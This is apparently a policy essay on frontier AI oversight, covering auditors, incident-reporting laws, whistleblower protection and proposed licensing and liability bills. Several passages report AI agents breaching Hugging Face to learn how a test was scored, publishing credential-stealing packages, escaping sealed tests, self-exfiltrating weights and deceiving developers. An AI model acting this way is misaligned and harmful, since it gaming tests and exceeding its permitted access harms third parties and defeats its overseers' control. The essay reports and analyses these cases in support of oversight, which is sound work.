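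The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where the law required polluting factories to hire private auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), randomly divided several hundred plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors chosen by the plants often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The assigned auditors were far less likely to do this, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

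The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a safety framework. Still, a state could assign auditors to frontier developers and collect the fees itself. The main difficulty would be finding enough independent auditors, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or would like to.

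### Access and publication

The Illinois auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for documents that would help someone steal a model, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding. The law also grants access to materials without specifying whether the auditor may run tests on the model, so a developer could argue that documents and logs are enough.

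Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. This is much better than the White House Accord, which lets companies keep their audits private. However, officials who ask to see the report also get it "with redactions". Another section exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so the legislature apparently expected officials to have some. A court may have to decide what officials can demand.

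### California's two laws on auditors

SB 315 requires the auditor to be competent but has no procedure for approving auditors in advance. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that deal with this question in California.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess a model's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is free of the assessed company's control. These organisations may take payment from the companies they assess, at market rates and regardless of the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, for example after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

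AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not look for a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier versions also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Neither rule appears in the final digest, though its general ban on relationships that impair independence might cover the second.

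The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative told a committee that a registry of AI auditors was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging them. She had a point, since registration might make a poor auditor look official. The final timetable partly meets the objection, because the criteria under SB 813 are due a year before the registry.

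Neither law requires developers to hire anyone. Under SB 813, no company needs a designated organisation or a covered audit to develop or release a model. The law prepares for assessments without requiring them, though *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says that California is "taking the lead" on assessing these risks. A developer might still want an audit in case someone sues it, because a court can treat the audit as relevant evidence. An early draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered stronger protection. If an approved body had certified the model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have attracted developers to certifiers, especially lenient ones.

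Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". She may be right if she means new legislation. The audits themselves will start later, since the Illinois duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

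### Officials and embedded evaluators

The EU relies more on its own officials. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these don't settle whether the developer complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Because the Commission appoints these experts, they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. But the Act doesn't require annual evaluations, so scrutiny depends largely on how many staff the AI Office has and what prompts it to investigate.

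Anthropic and OpenAI have promised a third arrangement, embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company instead of visiting for a single test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to admitting them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI.

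Embedded evaluators could see problems that an annual audit would find months too late. Before the Hugging Face breach, an evaluator inside OpenAI might have noticed that the test environment could reach the internet. But evaluators who share an office with a team for a year may come to see its problems as the team does. The pledges are also voluntary, so either company can end the arrangement. Anyone checking the pledges can ask who the evaluators are, whether they can see models in training, and whether they may publish without the company's permission.

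By early December 2026 none of the state audit duties had begun, and the companies still had until the end of the month to hire auditors under the accord. But outsiders had investigated at least one serious failure. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined the agents behind the Hugging Face breach and published its findings in August. It concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. An auditor could not have learned this by reading OpenAI's written policies.

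In Congress, leading proposals would require continuous independent evaluation and incident reports, but the Associated Press (AP) found no consensus on what could pass. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If so, auditors will need more access each year to maintain the same level of oversight.

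### Deadlines for reporting incidents

An incident report tells officials about a failure before the next audit. The deadlines vary a good deal:

| Law | First report | Sent to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office |
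| California SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | State emergency agency and attorney general |

In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California has a similar 24-hour rule.

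California and Illinois also let the public report incidents. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented this as one of SB 53's safety features. In Illinois, officials must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. If an AI agent entered a hospital's computers, the hospital could file a report that officials never review.

### Serious events that the definitions may miss

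A short reporting deadline doesn't help if an event falls outside the legal definition of an incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains how this could happen in Europe. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use, such as a medical device, and did not adapt it when they later added the rules on general-purpose models.

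The Hugging Face breach, in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, does not fit the definition well. Nobody died, and the platform is not critical infrastructure under EU law. Harm to property is the only plausible category, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which the agents did not damage.

In its guidelines, the Commission tried to fill the gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The code of practice does the same. Neither document binds a court, and a company could argue that both cover only attacks on a model, not attacks by one. The institute thinks the wording covers both kinds of attack. The guidelines give the example of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so the model can be the attacker.

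Unreleased models are a further problem because the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. OpenAI's internal model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July 2026, during the incident. The institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act. If the internal model had acted alone, the duty to report would have been much less certain.

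OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this. The definition is a problem because OpenAI may have had a defensible reading of the law in each case.

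The American statutes may miss even more. California and Illinois list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

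Under California's current law, a foreign state could steal a model's weights, or an agent could escape and attack another company, without the developer having to report either. The Institute for Law & AI recommends making such events reportable whether or not they cause harm. It also wants developers to report near misses and incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, since a smaller model could soon be as capable as today's largest. Incident reports currently need only a "short and plain" description and a few basic facts. Under the proposal, state officials could also investigate incidents, and developers would have to preserve evidence for five years.

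These changes would produce more reports, some of them trivial. A small office could overlook the important ones, so a legislature that widens the definition should also pay for staff to read the reports. In California, Executive Order N-9-26 already directs state officials to recommend an updated definition that covers breaches like the one at Hugging Face.

For Europe, the institute proposes clearer guidelines and more reward for candour. In aviation, people who report safety problems are exempt from some sanctions, and the AI Office could similarly promise to monitor, rather than punish, companies that report everything. The protection would need limits, or a developer could repeat the same failure and avoid punishment each time by reporting it.

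### Employees who report violations

An employee may know about an incident that her company has decided not to report. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against a covered employee who reports a concern to state or federal officials, her manager, or a colleague with authority to fix the problem. The protection applies if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company also can't use a contract to prevent her from reporting.

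Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures and send monthly updates to each employee who uses it. At least once a quarter, they must share the disclosures with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learns that Alder misled a customer about its tests would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists. California's protections are similar, while New York's act has none. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to violations of the AI Act. The directive also covers contractors and former employees, and protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the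 public is in imminent danger.

### One promise from 2023 to 2026: testing by outsiders

In July 2023 the signatories of the White House commitments promised to have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts. The commitments did not specify how long the experts would have, what they could see or what would happen if they found a serious problem.

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. This added a tester that the companies did not pay, but only for those two companies. The Seoul commitments of the same year reached more countries but had weaker wording. Signatories would consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and would explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing risks.

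The EU code of July 2025 restored much of the original promise and tied it to a legal duty. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they have searched for evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could qualify for it by starting its search late.

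Two months later, California's SB 53 made it illegal to make a false statement about outside testing but did not require the testing. In both California and New York, a developer can truthfully report that no outsider took part in its testing.

Illinois added an auditor, who must look for proof of outside testing if Alder's framework promises it but otherwise has no such testing to verify. The audit is also annual and may come months after the model's release, so it doesn't replace the test that the companies promised in 2023.

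Suppose Alder releases a powerful model in March 2028 without any outside testing, and its framework never promised any. This breaks the spirit of the 2023 commitment, but there is no penalty for that. The release is legal in California, New York and Illinois if Alder discloses that there was no outside testing. Only the EU requires Alder to justify itself, either by relying on an exception in the code or by showing that it met its duties in another way. Between 2023 and 2028, the law added penalties, documentation and an auditor, but the three states do not require the outside testing in the original commitment.

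A legislature could restore the testing requirement with a short clause: "A large frontier developer shall not deploy a new frontier model until a designated organisation has tested it for catastrophic risk." SB 813 will supply the designated organisations. The Illinois law already exempts handing over a model for evaluation from counting as deployment, so developers could arrange the test before their public report is due. The clause would still not specify what happens if the model fails.

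### How verification fails

Each of these failures leaves a sign that an official, journalist or board member can look for.

| Failure | Sign | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor depends on the developer | It never reports a material deviation, earns most of its income from one client, or sees its staff leave for the developer | The state assigns auditors and collects the fees; a waiting period before auditors can join the company; random repeat checks |
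| The auditor sees too little | The report cites policies but no logs, tests or interviews; long redactions have vague reasons | A legal right to test models and question staff; a published list of refused requests |
| The audit checks only the company's policy | Clean audits come before serious incidents | Separate tests of the model; a legal standard for adequate safeguards |
| The check comes too late | The report describes a model that the company has already replaced | Testing before release; embedded evaluators |
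| The developer doesn't report an event | Officials first hear of it from the victim, the press or an employee | Reports of specified events even without harm; a duty to detect incidents; protection for those who report |

A single sign proves little about whether a developer is complying. An auditor may find no deviations because there were none, and a developer that reports many incidents may be better at noticing them. A developer that reports nothing for a year while its rivals report dozens of incidents deserves a closer look, but SB 53 gives the state office that receives the reports no power to order one.

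## Deciding who may stop a release and who pays for harm

SB 53 does not let California officials take a model off the market, even after an alarming incident report. The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn, and several American proposals from late 2026 would create a similar power. The proposals differ on who would hold that power, how much evidence of danger they would need to use it, and whether developers would have to compensate the people they harm.

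### Five ways to control a dangerous model

Suppose Alder, the imaginary large developer, has trained a model that is very good at breaking into computers.

Under a licensing law, Alder would have to submit the model to an agency and wait for approval. Releasing it earlier would be illegal even if it turned out to be harmless. OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS. A 2023 framework from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal would have made licences conditional on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. Under a 2025 Senate bill described on congress.wiki, officials would first have run a testing programme and then used the results to recommend licensing requirements.

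If the law instead lets officials or judges order a halt, Alder can release the model when it likes, and the government has to act to stop it. Such an order is useful only if Alder can obey it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). But no order can recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

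Limits on development apply before there is anything to release. A law could cap the computing power Alder uses for a certain kind of research, or make it wait between models. The case for such limits is that a model can do damage before it is released, as OpenAI's model did at Hugging Face.

A duty of care requires Alder to take reasonable precautions, and a court usually decides after harm has occurred whether it did. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless if it skips a precaution for which B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. A hospital that sued Alder would have to show which precaution was missing, which is difficult for an outsider who doesn't know how an AI laboratory works.

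Under strict liability, the hospital would only have to prove that Alder's model caused the damage. Alder would pay even if it had been careful. Courts have long applied this rule to people who use explosives or keep wild animals, and an AI agent that escapes from a test is in some ways like an escaped animal.

### Prevention before release and payment afterwards

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $40 million in delay and reduces the chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage from 1% to 0.2%. The safeguard prevents expected damage of 0.8% × $10 billion = $80 million, so it is worth having.

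If the developer is strictly liable and can pay in full, spending $40 million on the safeguard saves it $80 million in expected compensation, so it has a financial reason to do so without an official's order. But a company worth $2 billion cannot lose more than $2 billion. The safeguard saves it only 0.8% × $2 billion = $16 million, so it does better financially by taking the risk. Strict liability would give the company a financial reason to buy the safeguard only if it were worth more than $5 billion.

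A duty of care does slightly better here. A developer that took reasonable care owes nothing for the harm, so the company compares the safeguard's $40 million cost with a 1% chance of losing everything it has, and adopts the safeguard if the company is worth more than $4 billion. This assumes that the court would recognise the missing safeguard as a reasonable one. If judges get this wrong, the advantage can disappear.

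The leading developers are worth far more than these amounts, and Anthropic could presumably pay $10 billion. But most of a valuation of over $1 trillion rests on investors' expectations about the future, and an accident that killed thousands of people might wipe out that value before any claim reached court. Compensation also cannot help the people who died. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works best when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, and that regulation works best when a company could not pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. Liability is a good way to cover the cost of cleaning up after a break-in, but preventing a biological attack requires rules that apply beforehand.

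The United States regulates nuclear power through both licensing and liability rules. To get a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an operator must show that it has financial protection against an accident. Each large site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage. The insurance matters because a licence does not guarantee safety. The reactor that partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979 was licensed and had been in commercial service for only about three months.

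A pool like the one for US nuclear reactors would be harder to set up for AI. More than 90 reactors share the cost of an accident, but there are only about five frontier developers, and a copied model can cause damage anywhere rather than in one region. A cap on liability is also a subsidy, because someone else bears the rest of the risk. Legislators could still borrow the idea of requiring proof of insurance before release. A small company that could not pay for an accident would then at least need an insurer willing to cover it.

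Legislators also have to decide whether official approval protects a developer from lawsuits. If it does, victims bear the losses caused by the agency's mistakes. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection, would create consequences for breaching the other duties in one federal blueprint. But the blueprint stated liability as a single principle, which someone would have to turn into a standard that a court could apply.

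Existing law allows some claims. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks. The case may show how far existing law applies, though a judgment could take years.

### The restrictions of June 2026

The US government stopped the use of a frontier model before Congress had passed any law on the subject. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that the White House had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security. The mood in Washington changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, because the model was skilled at cyberattacks.

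On 2 June, President Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. It directed agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order stated explicitly that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

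Ten days later, the export control directive barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos and Fable. According to Anthropic, access to both models stopped that day, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed on 1 July (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* says Washington forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A restriction on foreigners may have stopped access for everyone because a company cannot easily check the citizenship of customers it serves online.

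The government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, as ARI noted, but did not order it to. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July. A request needs no legal basis and creates no legal duty, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor.

The government based its action against Anthropic on export control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. This law can affect a company's business at home because American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Its application to this case is debatable, since Mythos customers receive only answers while the weights stay on the developer's computers, and the Commerce Department has in the past treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. Anthropic might have had trouble getting a judge to consider this argument, because the main statute for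 civilian technology, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. A company can still claim that the government violated the Constitution.

This is why Hashim and colleagues could say that a licensing bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A developer that may lose its best product overnight has good reason to ask officials before a release, which is most of what a licence requires. Supporters of a licensing law can use the June events to argue that it would be a smaller change than it sounds, while people who distrust such power can object that there was no published test that the models had failed, no deadline for the decision, and no ordinary route of appeal. Both arguments are sound, because the practice resembled licensing in its effect on the companies but lacked the procedures that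 make a licensing agency accountable.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime for advanced models. Independent verification organisations would test a model, and the developer could not release it without approval. The regulator would be a new body in the Commerce Department, as in the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act.

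Schiff's reasoning resembles the prisoner's dilemma. In October he said there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to last (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). In September he had wanted legislation to require independent monitors inside all the companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

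Requiring a licence only for public release leaves an important gap, because a developer can run the model internally for months without anyone's approval.

### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would cover that gap. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

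That liability rule fits the Hugging Face breach well, because nobody at OpenAI intended the attack and the victim was an outsider. It fits less well if a criminal tells a model to attack a hospital and the model does so, because the criminal intended the attack even though the developer did not. Legislators would need to specify whose intention counts.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the power to stop models as a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said of the bill that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before their systems are widely used. Her remark puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a licence does, although the draft is formally a standards statute.

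Emergency orders to halt would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only 18 months after the bill passed. Hashim and colleagues, who consider this the strongest of the three bills, call the delay its biggest problem. An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and a standard written in a hurry could be worse than none. But parts of the bill need little preparation, such as liability, which relies on existing courts.

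### The revised FRONTIER Act

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, relied on private verifiers. An official in the Commerce Department would license and oversee them, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year, and if one of them found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

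Trahan published a summary of her revised bill on 19 November but had not published the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It keeps the independent verifiers and the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

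If a law lets an official block a model but sets no safety standard, the developer will not know in advance what the model has to achieve, and an official who blocks it will have to explain to a judge what "dangerous" means. In September ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked Senate leaders for a law that would let the government, rather than companies, set mandatory safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet that request. Its defenders could answer that nobody yet knows enough to write the standards.

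### The Senate draft and two other proposals

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on its terms, which was based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

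Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A month later, a deal seemed a long way off (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Without a text, we cannot know whether the duty of care would let victims sue or only let officials enforce it.

In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a bill of its own. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The judge would need to find a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under the bill, what happened to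 Anthropic in June would have required a judge's agreement. AFP reported that Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but wrote on X that he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would give the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA would have 30 days to review a model before release and could take 30 more. The developer could generally release the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

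### The four main proposals compared

Hashim and colleagues report new liability rules only for the SAFE AI Act, so the table lists existing law for the other two congressional bills they cover.

| | Who tests | Who may block a model | Who pays for harm | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department regulator, by withholding approval | Whoever is liable under existing law | No date reported |
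| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | The developer, for its model's unintended actions against third parties | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government; in the July version, a court at an attorney general's request | Whoever is liable under existing law | No date reported |
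| Senate draft (September) | Undecided | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Possibly a developer that breaches its duty of care | No published text |

The four proposals would give officials different powers in an uncertain case. Suppose Alder plans a release in March, and evaluators find that its agents escaped from a sealed test in 3 of 50 runs. Nobody knows what the agents would do outside. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval until Alder explained the escapes. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could compare the result with a government standard, if one existed by then. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, officials could act but would have no federal standard to cite. Under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that a disaster was near, and the escapes alone would not establish that.

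People who think wrongly delaying a model is a modest loss will prefer the earlier rules in that list, while those who think officials often see dangers that don't exist will prefer the judge.

### Limits on development itself

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI make companies "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could require them to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. People propose such limits because they worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors and progress becomes too fast for people to supervise.

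California may act sooner. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). Wiblin explains that the cap would apply to the computing power a company uses to have AIs do AI research. The recommendations need legislation to take effect.

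A cap on computing power is easier to measure than a cap on capabilities, because chip use can be logged and there is no agreed unit of intelligence. But inspectors would still have to decide what counts as AI research by an AI. If an engineer has an idea and 500 AI agents test it overnight, the work is partly the engineer's. A company near its limit would have a strong reason to give engineers a nominal role in as many experiments as possible.

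On 30 November, Amodei suggested a different limit, under which a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). One advantage of such a wait is that it has the most effect when progress is fastest. If a company needs 300 days to build each generation, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by less than a third. If AI cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long, and the company completes about three generations a year instead of twelve. This calculation assumes that the company cannot use its older models to make progress on the successor during the wait, but it probably could.

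Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Under Sanders's plan, companies would suspend advanced development until a new federal department had set safety requirements. The plan would also permanently ban superintelligence, with decades in prison for executives who broke the law. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* gives the definition of superintelligence as AI that exceeds a human brain's abilities in most functions, or that could threaten humanity. Someone would have to list the functions and decide how many make "most". "Could threaten humanity" is even vaguer, and prosecutors need a clear definition to send someone to prison.

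Amodei rejected calls for a ban, saying that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Casar answered, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." His complaint is fair, since Amodei's waiting period would bind nobody until a legislature adopted it. But it does not address the concern about other countries, which is hardest to resolve when the proposal is a ban.

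### Delay

People go without a model's benefits during the approval process. If the model is good at finding security flaws, those people may include engineers who would have used it to fix their own systems.

Drug regulation has dealt with this problem since 1938, when a law allowed American companies to sell new drugs 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected or extended the period. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety, and the drug was still not on sale in the United States when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects in late 1961. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The American AI Security Act would use the older default, which limits delay but lets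 a product through if a reviewer slower or less persistent than Kelsey fails to object in time.

Strict approval also had drawbacks. Critics argued in the 1970s that American patients were dying while they waited for drugs that Europeans could already buy. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund more reviewers, and decisions have become much faster. The FDA's oversight also begins before a drug is ready for sale. A company must notify the agency and wait 30 days before giving a new drug to volunteers, which is a fair precedent for testing AI models before internal use.

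The comparison with drug approval has limits. The FDA normally takes about ten months to decide on a new drug, by which time a frontier model might be out of date. A drug also mostly harms the people who take it. Its effects show up in trials with thousands of patients, whereas AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test. These differences support a shorter review for AI, but not releasing a model without one.

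A review of 30 to 60 days would be close to what the industry already accepts. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A fixed period is also easier to plan around than an order without warning, like the one in June.

### Advantage to the largest companies

Strict rules can suit the companies that already lead the market. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". He adds that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend huge sums and are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. The article cites a Mozilla estimate from September that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American models.

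Licensing would seriously hurt those rivals. A regulator might reasonably refuse to approve the release of a dangerous model's weights, since nobody could take them back, while approving an equally capable model that stays on its developer's computers. That decision could be right on safety grounds and still protect the incumbents from their most serious competition. The motives of the companies that ask for such a rule are a good reason to have outsiders write it, though they don't show whether the rule is justified.

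The usual way to protect competition is to exempt smaller developers, though this leaves some capable models unchecked. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue is above $500 million or its annual AI research spending is above $1 billion. Strict liability without compulsory insurance can also favour small and careless firms, because a start-up with few assets has less to lose in court than a large company does.

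### Political use of the power to stop models

An official who can stop a release can use that power to punish the developer. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and restricted the company's models four months later, so it was inevitable that people would suspect retaliation. The timing does not prove it, since Mythos raised a real security concern and officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, and without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether that difference was due to the models or to politics.

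A statute can reduce this danger by requiring written reasons, setting a deadline, and letting a judge review the decision. The Senate draft would let a company go to court after an order is issued, whereas Anthropic's bill would require the government to go to court before it can issue one. Anthropic's approach protects the company better, but an agent that is already breaking into hospitals could do more harm before the hearing. Legislators could combine the two by letting an official stop a model for, say, ten days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer, which is how courts often handle other emergencies.

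These protections work less well against favouritism. A company will sue if the regulator wrongly blocks its model, but if the regulator wrongly approves a friend's model, the people at risk may never find out. Publishing the reasons for approvals as well as refusals would help, and so would letting outside groups challenge them.

The government used this discretion in June without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one would not remove it. The realistic choice is whether to set rules for its use. This is a strong argument for legislation, provided that the new law also stops officials from using export controls for this purpose. If they could still use them whenever a court refused to stop a model, the judge's decision would have little effect.

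### Whether officials know enough

A Washington Examiner contributor supports private verifiers because the tests that a government agency would need "don't exist yet". The Foundation for American Innovation adds that verifiers would compete, because no developer wants to hire one known for being slow or incompetent. It also says the Commerce Department could take away the licence of a verifier that did biased or shoddy work.

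Competition would probably make verifiers faster, but it is less clear that it would make them stricter. Developers choose their own verifier, and a developer that wants to release a model next week may prefer one who finds nothing. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen matters a great deal. If nobody has a reliable test for whether an agent will escape, that counts against relying on private verifiers as well as on the government.

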